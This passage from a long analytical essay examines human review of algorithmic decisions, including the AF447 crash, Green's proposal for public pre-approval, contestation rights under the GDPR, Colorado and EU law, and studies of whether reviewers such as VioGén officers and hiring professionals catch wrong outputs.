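Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The angle became so extreme that the computer classed the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but each time a pilot did so, the readings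 became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correction seem to cause the problem. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Some mentioned only further down that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it handed control back as designed. That left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. They made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they should have had the time and knowledge to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice taking over when the automation stopped.

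On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash and found them "solely and entirely responsible", as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. Both companies had blamed pilot error, and a lower court had acquitted them in 2023. The presiding appeal judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Both companies plan to appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutors' position. A court can therefore move the blame back to the organisations, but this ruling came almost 17 years after the crash and may not stand.

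The same can happen on a smaller scale at a bank, where the log includes the name of the officer who confirmed a wrongful refusal but not the name of the manager who gave officers two minutes per file.

### Green's alternative

Green would keep human review but move the main safeguard to an earlier point, when an agency decides whether to use an algorithm at all. The agency would have to justify that decision in writing and get the justification approved before launch.

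The justification begins with "red lines", uses that Green would ban no matter how accurate the software is, such as facial recognition by police. For everything else, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the specific task, and outsiders can examine its code and training data. The tests should be stricter for more serious decisions.

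| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

Suppose a council wants to use a commercial credit score to decide which residents in hardship get a small loan. Assessing hardship requires a good deal of judgment, and the score was built to predict repayment by ordinary borrowers, so the council's officers should decide without it. If the council validated the score on its own residents and the vendor opened its model to inspection, the plan would move to the bottom right. The council could then show officers the score if it had evidence that seeing it improved their decisions.

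If people and software will work together, Green wants the agency to test the combination before launch and monitor it afterward. The agency has to show that oversight works, and should assume until then that it will fail.

Green models the public approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the City Council discusses it at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests "notice and comment", the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and has to respond to them. This is a much weaker check because the agency still makes the final decision, whereas Cambridge residents can at least vote against the councillors who approved a system.

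### What governments require now

In 2022 Green found that no policy required agencies to get public approval or to test reviewers and software together before launch. Some governments now require parts of the proposal.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), sets the American government's rules. It calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a serious decision. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them for harm, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. This resembles the first half of Green's proposal, but an agency could test its software thoroughly and still not know whether its officials notice mistakes. An agency's own chief AI officer can also waive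 a requirement, although the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB.

Adding a human reviewer can even exempt a system from these rules. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it. The agency then doesn't have to test the tool or assess its impact.

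This is very close to what Green warned about, because an agency that promises a review no longer has to test. OPM argues that the official's independent review supplies its own justification for the decision, so merely having a person present would not be enough. The distinction is reasonable, but an agency that has tested nothing can't know whether its officials are reviewing independently or agreeing with a summary. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step, but worried that tools with a large effect on hiring would escape basic safeguards.

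In Canada, ministers must approve the systems with the highest impact. This is closer to the public approval Green wants, though the public has no vote. But Canada's rules for high-impact systems also rely on a person making the final decision, and Green trusts that safeguard least.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. Its oversight duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect yet, but the draft standard for them covers testing for automation bias, which could produce some of the evidence that Green wants.

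### Replies to Green

Approval can become as much a formality as review. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), an institution can govern a well-designed system that everyone understands and still fail to oversee it. Councillors may receive a long report that the vendor helped to write and approve it ten minutes later. New York's law on hiring software has a related weakness, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. Even when councillors are careless, Green's proposal has the advantage of leaving a public record of who approved what. This would make it harder for a council that accepted weak evidence about its reviewers to blame them later.

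Institutional approval also judges a system by its average performance. The score of 516 came from somebody else's unpaid debt, and a council could examine the scoring model for a year without finding that entry, so the applicant needs somebody to look at the file now. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about oversight through overall performance, which scales well but "sees individual harm late".

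An officer who misses most subtle errors will probably still notice an obvious one, such as a software update that deletes every applicant's income. Michigan had nobody checking its fully automated fraud findings for such errors. Green's table would allow software to decide alone only where it is trustworthy and little judgment is needed, but trustworthy software can break too. An agency can keep a reviewer to catch such failures without counting the reviewer as a reason to buy the system.

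Green's default can also do harm. If an agency lacks evidence that software helps, people go on deciding as before, and nobody asks them to prove that they decide well. If the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues is even roughly right, each year of waiting for approval keeps people in jail whom an algorithm could have released with no increase in crime. Green replies that governments can reject an algorithm and still reform bail in other ways. They can, but a city that rejects the software may not make those reforms.

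Later writers have mostly accepted Green's warning but disagreed about the remedy. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They note that the phrase comes from engineering, where an operator's instructions feed back into the machine and change what it does. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed. A bank can therefore truthfully describe an officer who only receives a copy of each refusal as "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues also argue that laws which exempt systems with a human role reward companies for claiming one. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That supports Green's doubts about review, but people and AI together could still do better than an agency's staff did without AI.

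*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) agrees that oversight can create an "illusion of control" and turn reviewers into scapegoats. It proposes defining reviewers' responsibilities and measuring their performance, but admits that regulators don't yet have good ways to measure it. Green also wants evidence about reviewers but, unlike the paper, would keep the system out of use until the agency has it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes combining the safeguards according to what is at stake. The institution approves the system, staff monitor it, and a person decides each case where the sum is large or the affected person is vulnerable. An officer would read every application for the council's hardship loans, since all the applicants are vulnerable. A bank might reserve individual review for its largest loans. The applicant with 516 points who wanted an ordinary loan would still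 get an automatic refusal and have to challenge it.

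## The case for the affected person's right to contest

The applicant with 516 points knows that the unpaid bill belongs to somebody else, but nobody at the bank does. A loan officer would have to suspect the entry and find time to check it, whereas the applicant would recognise the mistake on sight and loses the loan if nobody fixes it. Supporters of a right to contest want institutions to use that knowledge. They want the bank to explain its refusal, hear the applicant's objection, and have someone with the power to change the outcome answer it.

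Contests can correct wrongful loan refusals but will rarely reveal bad approvals, because people who get a loan by mistake seldom complain.

### From hearings to design

The right to contest owes a lot to due process, the American constitutional rule that government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away something like a benefit. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that software was undermining both notice and hearings. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the software. A claimant who lost food aid because of one of these rules could go to a hearing, but neither the claimant nor the hearing officer could easily find out which rule the computer had applied. Citron wanted systems to record the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain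 in detail any reliance on the computer's answer.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban also considered private companies. They compared how fully existing laws that let people contest decisions spell out the procedure, and whether those laws also give the challenger a substantive rule to rely on. American credit card law is detailed on both counts, with deadlines for disputing a bill and for answering the dispute. Kaminski and Urban called the GDPR's right to contest "barely articulated", because the regulation doesn't specify what grounds count, who should decide or how quickly.

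Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2023) treat contestability as a matter of design. They argue that a contestable system needs explanations, a channel for requesting human review and tools that let outsiders examine it, and that its developers should keep checking it after launch. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They leave experts and institutions to decide whether the model should be used at all. The narrower definition is easier to test on a single refusal, but it excludes cases where the rule itself is at fault.

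### What a person can demand

| Law | What the person can demand | Main limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest | Solely automated decisions only | In force since 2018 |
| UK: Article 22C | The same, plus information about the decision | Solely automated decisions only | In force since 5 February 2026 |
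| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a review | Depends on high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | Written reasons for serious decisions, and a review with a written reply within two weeks | Platform workers only | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Instructions for correcting data, and human review and reconsideration | Review only where "commercially reasonable" | Starts 1 January 2027; detailed rules in draft at the October hearing |
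| California: privacy regulations | The output and how the business used it; an opt-out or a human appeal | Several exceptions | Duties start 1 January 2027 |

Article 22(3) applies when a company makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or because the person has explicitly consented. If some other law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Neither Article 22(3) nor its British counterpart helps the applicant with 563 points if the officer's two-minute review was genuine. Article 86 would help, because it covers decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. But it gives the applicant only a right to an explanation, and only where EU law doesn't already provide one.

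Platform workers have the most specific rights. Under the EU Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. If a review finds that the platform infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision or, where it can't, pay compensation. A worker's rights in practice still depend on the national law that implements the directive.

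In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the "primary evidence" and not "default to the system output". For a loan, primary evidence would presumably mean documents such as payslips and the creditor's own records. These requirements describe a useful review better than anything in the GDPR. But the Colorado General Assembly required such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a bank might argue that a careful second look at a small loan costs more than the loan earns. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a presumption in the August draft that would favour review after severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, but the denial of an ordinary bank loan would probably not qualify.

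The Colorado law also excludes predictions and scores from the duty to correct data, so the applicant at 563 can only ask for the review. California's rules don't mention correction, Zweifel-Keegan notes, but they require a business to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt.

An applicant whom a Colorado bank ignores can't sue under the new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the work, which it assumed would take 0.4 of a full-time job. Crenshaw reports that the department has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but complains that the promise isn't binding. The department is therefore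 unlikely to give much attention in 2027 to one unanswered letter about a loan.

### What the refusal letter has to contain

People need to know the grounds for a decision to contest it. Colorado gives companies 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it and explain the system's role. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have also required companies to give the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. If a score was among the reasons, the company would have had to disclose it and identify the personal data it was based on. In the draft's example, a landlord who demands a larger deposit tells the tenant about a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. The department has since revised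 the draft.

A truthful reason can still be too vague to contest. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a graduate student's comment on the October draft, gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information". If the applicant were told that the record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, they could dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. The student also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

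The leading European case on explanations of automated decisions is C-203/22, which the CJEU decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, but the dispute continued over how much it had to disclose, and a Vienna court referred the matter to the CJEU.

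Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The judges held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. They tied the duty to explain to the right to contest a decision, which people can't use properly if they don't know how the company reached it.

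The company had also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't refuse access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise, because the company can avoid publishing its formula without being the judge of its own claim. In Colorado, by contrast, a company that withholds a trade secret only has to tell the consumer that it is withholding one.

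### Why an explanation may not be enough

Suppose the bank follows the judges' suggestion and tells the applicant with 563 points, "You would have been approved if you had made no account inquiries in the past year." This counterfactual explanation is true, because the score would then have been 680. It helps with recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. The applicant can wait a year and apply again. But the explanation doesn't show that the bank should have approved this application, which is what the applicant would have to argue to contest the decision.

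Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this point formally. They assume that the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and that it has chosen a threshold τ for how likely repayment must be. Let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would repay, let *x* be the true facts about the applicant, and let *x̃* be the facts on file. Then

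- the decision that the facts warrant is to approve if P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) > τ
- the decision that the bank makes is to approve if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

where *p̂* is the model's estimate. An applicant has strong grounds to contest if the two lines give different answers.

A counterfactual can't establish that a person's own refusal was a mistake. One of Freiesleben and colleagues' artificial examples, put in terms of loans, gives each person a number between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying. The bank wants to approve those at 0.5 or above, but a bad model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 instead. It refuses a person at 0.2, who correctly points out that a nearly identical applicant just above 0.25 got a loan. The model's mistake, though, was approving that applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues call this showing an error "somewhere", and most models have errors somewhere. They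 reach similar results for two other popular methods, LIME, which estimates whether each fact pushed the result up or down, and Anchors, which looks for a few facts that nearly always produce the same decision.

They propose three better kinds of evidence, and each attacks a different part of the comparison between the two decisions.

Wrong data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision, because *x̃* differs from *x*. Once the applicant with a score of 516 proves that the debt is somebody else's, the corrected score is well above the threshold. The bank can hardly object without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to see their data and try out other values. SCHUFA's published points already let applicants do this for its own score, but not for whatever the bank adds.

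The next kind, predictive multiplicity, concerns *p̂*. A modeller makes some arbitrary choices, and other choices could have produced an equally accurate model that disagrees about particular people. The American university's two admissions models, for example, gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally accurate models, and 70 refuse the applicant at 563 while 30 approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so Freiesleben and colleagues put the chance that a randomly chosen model gets this applicant wrong at 30 percent or more. That is a good reason to look at the file again, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, since the 70 models that refused may be right.

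### Overruling evidence

Their third kind comes from outside the model. Overruling evidence is a further fact *e* that would change the decision if the bank took it into account. For a refused applicant,

P(*Y* = 1 | *x*) ≤ τ but P(*Y* = 1 | *x*, *e*) > τ

This resembles Meehl's broken-leg case, except that the affected person supplies the fact, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it. In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often lack iron. But this vegan has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply.

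The loan case is harder. Suppose 66 percent of people who score 563 would repay, and the bank approves a loan only if the chance of repayment is above 80 percent. To raise the applicant's chance from 66 to 80 percent, a new fact must be about twice as common among repayers as among defaulters. The applicant explains that the three inquiries were part of a search for a cheaper account. If 30 percent of repayers and 25 percent of defaulters could truthfully say the same, the chance of repayment rises to 70 percent, and the refusal stands. The applicant then produces a letter confirming a permanent job, which the model doesn't consider. If 60 percent of repayers but only 25 percent of defaulters could produce such a letter, whether or not they had been looking for a cheaper account, the chance rises from 70 to about 85 percent, and the bank should approve the loan.

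These percentages are invented, and the main practical problem is that the bank doesn't have real ones. It never recorded employers' letters, and it doesn't know how the people it refused would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the applicant has to argue why the fact matters, and that the result is often a negotiation. An articulate applicant with good paperwork will probably do better in that negotiation than an equally reliable applicant without it.

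They also offer a proof that an ideal model with more evidence never makes more wrong decisions on average. This holds at a threshold of 50 percent but can fail at the bank's 80 percent. Suppose everyone in a group has an 85 percent chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and is wrong in 15 percent of cases. A new fact divides the group into halves with chances of 75 and 95 percent. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and is wrong in 40 percent of cases across the whole group. If a bad loan costs €4,000 and a lost good one €1,000, the bank's average loss still falls from €600 to €475 per applicant. New evidence therefore helps the bank pursue its own aims, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mistaken refusals.

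### Enough for a review, or enough to win

Huang and Grote argue that an explanation need only give the affected person enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual can sometimes meet this standard. If the bank tells the applicant at 516, "You would have been approved without the settled default," the applicant will know at once that the record is wrong.

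But any one refusal has many true counterfactual explanations. The applicant at 516 might also have passed 600 with an older bank account and more years at the same address. If the bank offers that explanation, the applicant learns nothing about the false debt. Banks have some reason to prefer it, since it doesn't invite a complaint. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing explanations in this self-serving way. To catch wrong data, they recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm that its records are correct. This would cost little and would reveal the error behind the score of 516 whichever explanation the bank gave.

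Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination, a ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. "You would have been offered an interview if you were white" may be all that a rejected candidate needs to contest the decision. But the right counterfactual can be hard to find. A model might reject a black woman whom it would also have rejected as a white woman or a black man, but would have accepted as a white man, so somebody has to test combinations of characteristics. With three characteristics, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

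Huang and Grote would therefore let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, since someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They would also provide caseworkers, because people often don't know which of their circumstances matter. They compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own habits but needs a doctor to ask the right questions. At the bank, a caseworker might tell the applicant at 563 to stop explaining the inquiries and find the employer's letter.

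### Burden, cost and gaming

A right to contest puts work on the person the decision has just harmed. Huang and Grote point out that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, while the affected person has to find the error in an individual decision. That person may be ill, short of money or unable to read the decision letter. This is the most serious objection to the right, because the people with the most to lose may be the least able to use it. Caseworkers would reduce the burden, but none of the laws in the table requires anyone to provide them.

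Contests also cost money. A bank would have to train extra models to measure multiplicity and pay staff to read whatever applicants send. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses. Reviews on request need not be expensive, though. If the bank refuses 316 people a month, one in ten contests, and each review takes 45 minutes, staff need about 24 hours a month. Reviewing all 316 refusals would take 237 hours. Freiesleben and colleagues say that if an institution can't support contests, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

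People who learn how a model works may also game it. An applicant could put off opening a new account until after the loan is approved, which raises the score without making repayment more likely. Huang and Grote worry that better-off people will do this more successfully and that inequality will grow. This risk comes mostly from explanations of how to score higher. An applicant who proves that a debt belongs to somebody else isn't gaming the model, and the bank can verify an employer's letter with a phone call.

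Finally, a successful contest may change one decision without changing the rule. If the bank approves the applicant at 563, the next person with the same three inquiries still loses 117 points. Citron argued that a hearing can expose a faulty rule that affects thousands of people, so it may be worth paying for an expert even when a single claim is small. That works if whoever hears the case can also change the rule. At the bank, a loan officer hears the objection, but SCHUFA sets the points and may never learn that the applicant won.

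## Do reviewers notice wrong outputs?

Institutions and their critics often judge reviewers by the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewers change. But good and bad reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with two possible outcomes, and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all and changes 50 has an override rate of 5%, whether those changes correct every error or reverse 50 correct decisions and leave 100 wrong.

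| Reviewer | Wrong outputs changed (of 50) | Right outputs changed (of 950) | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds some errors | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Chooses at random | about 2.5 | about 47.5 | about 95 |

The override rate is 5 percent in every row, whether or not the reviewer notices errors. The reviewer who finds some errors changes 40 percent of the wrong outputs and 3 percent of the right ones. The reviewer who chooses at random changes 5 percent of each.

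An override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have caught. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get, and clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. If the software got even 5 percent of the profiles wrong, the clerks must have missed at least four in five errors. But if it was nearly always right, they may have missed very few. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019 after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis.

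### VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer marks each of 35 risk indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon, as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. The rating determines her protection, from occasional follow-up calls to round-the-clock surveillance.

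Officers keep VioGén's rating in about 95 percent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, treats this as a sign that the system is in practice automated. The figure is weak support for that conclusion because officers can only raise a rating, so the 95 percent would include any officers who thought the rating was too high.

The figure is also old. It comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), and a 2019 revision of the system nearly doubled the number of high-risk cases. Officials still gave The New York Times about the same percentage for a 2024 investigation, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*.

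The reporters also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them. The software had rated 55 of them, or 56 percent, as negligible or low risk, while it rated 83 percent of all active cases in 2024 as facing little risk. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower. The comparison is rough, because the judicial reports go back to 2010 and the mix of ratings has changed since then.

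The ratings are therefore informative, and the 55 deaths don't prove that 55 mistakes were made, because a low estimate can be reasonable even when the woman is later harmed. According to the Interior Ministry, about 14 percent of women rated low risk and 8 percent of those rated negligible reported further harm, and no officer could have identified all of them in advance. Reviewers should be judged on whether they had, or could have obtained, a reason to doubt the rating.

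Reviewers could probably have noticed some wrong outputs. In January 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police accepted the rating, and he killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told reporters that the police never interviewed them. The police also didn't interview administrators at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble.

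In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order. The judge could have checked her rating of negligible risk but instead used it as evidence, along with her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state.

Eticas could not study such failures systematically, because the ministry never gave it access to VioGén's data. Instead, it used public records on 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting their partners, and found that 71 had received no protection. Either a low rating or a judge's decision could explain this, so the audit can't separate the software's errors from those of the people using it. Its finding that women without children were less likely to get protection is based on only 21 women. Eticas also interviewed 31 survivors found through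 a support foundation, and accepts that these findings don't generalise.

The Interior Ministry objects to judging VioGén by the ratings of homicide victims. It told the reporters that some of the women died more than a year after their first assessment, and some were killed by a different partner. This is a fair objection, since officers can't assess a man the woman hasn't met yet. The ministry also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. But VioGén came with standard protection measures and regular follow-up, which may have reduced attacks even if the ratings were poor. The fall also doesn't show whether officers correct wrong ratings.

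In 2024 VioGén covered 92,000 active cases, and the government still refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Officials were considering whether to add AI that could use more data sources.

### Experiments with biased advice

Researchers can measure more directly whether reviewers notice errors by giving them advice with a known fault. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues did this for the European Commission with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

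The applicants were about 500 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Professionals earned more if the people they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

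About a third of the professionals worked without advice. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but followed neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

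The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without it, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. So a system's bias can influence reviewers even when they resist most of its advice.

This is good evidence that a warning doesn't make reviewers filter out discrimination. It is weaker evidence that they overlook errors, because the generic AI was also the better predictor. Bankers would have earned about 120 points by following it and 115 by following the fair AI, so those who cared mainly about their earnings had no reason to trust the generic AI less. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

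Reviewers deferred far more in a University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of particular races. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. With a moderately biased AI, participants followed its bias, and with a severely biased one, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90 percent of the time.

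According to HR Dive, lead author Kyra Wilson concluded that people go along with such a system unless its bias is obvious. But even when the AI was severely biased, about nine in ten choices matched its own.

One likely reason reviewers miss wrong outputs is that each choice looks reasonable by itself. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) had online participants play a hiring manager and choose between pairs of candidates. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI's recommendation, then 20 alone again. Of the 20 pairs with a recommendation, 14 had a man and a woman. In those pairs, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the others.

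About half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B had been more educated. The explanation described a real difference between the candidates, but the software had chosen by gender.

When the candidates were comparably qualified, participants followed the biased advice about 70 percent of the time, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only eight of the 294 participants reported noticing any systematic bias, in response to an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the tool. A more direct question might have prompted more reports. The experiment also had no group with unbiased advice, so it can't show whether the bias made participants follow the AI any less.

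The explanations did have an effect later. In the final 20 pairs, participants who hadn't seen any explanations leaned toward the gender that the AI had favoured, while those who had seen them leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because participants were implicitly aware of the bias. The explanations may therefore have replaced one bias with another, though this result comes from only 130 participants.

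Similarly, if a lending model gives too low a score to everyone who has recently moved house, each refusal will look plausible, and a loan officer who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a real malfunction and found more encouraging results. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from the county's records. The score estimates how likely the child is to enter care outside the home or become the subject of another call.

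The county later discovered a glitch in the software. Some of its database queries about families' histories wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Most were the same or very close, but some errors moved a case across the threshold above which the software labels an investigation "mandatory" and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

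Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required that approval. This is probably because they could open the records themselves, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) notes in its summary of the research. Suppose a query returned zero earlier reports about a family that had three. A worker who looked up the family's history would see all three and have good reason to investigate despite a low score.

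This is better evidence of what happens at work than the hiring experiments are, because the staff were making real decisions and did not know that anyone would study their response to errors. But it doesn't prove that they recognised the errors, because a worker who ignored the score and judged every call from the records would also disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. Some staff may have done this, but they can't all have, since screening decisions changed markedly after the score was introduced.

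The glitch was also unusually easy to catch, because the software produced wrong scores from correct records. The score of 516, by contrast, is based on a false debt in the credit record itself, so an officer who compares the score with the record will see no discrepancy.

Reviewers may also catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low.

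### Why reviewers defer

Reviewers defer partly because checking takes time. In earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people relied more on a system when the task was complex or time was short, and less when they had to answer to others for the result. Spanish police seem to fit this pattern. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on VioGén's ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

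The type of task may matter too. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as locating a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion in predictions of human behavior. This would explain why the Commission's professionals resisted advice about who would repay a loan, but not why people in the Washington experiment followed advice about job candidates so closely.

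Reviewers may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. The best evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges decide within minutes, over the phone, whether people who have been arrested must post money to leave jail. Before June 2011, judges could already hear each defendant's risk level, which a points system classed as low, moderate or high. A new state law then added a recommendation not to require money from low- or moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

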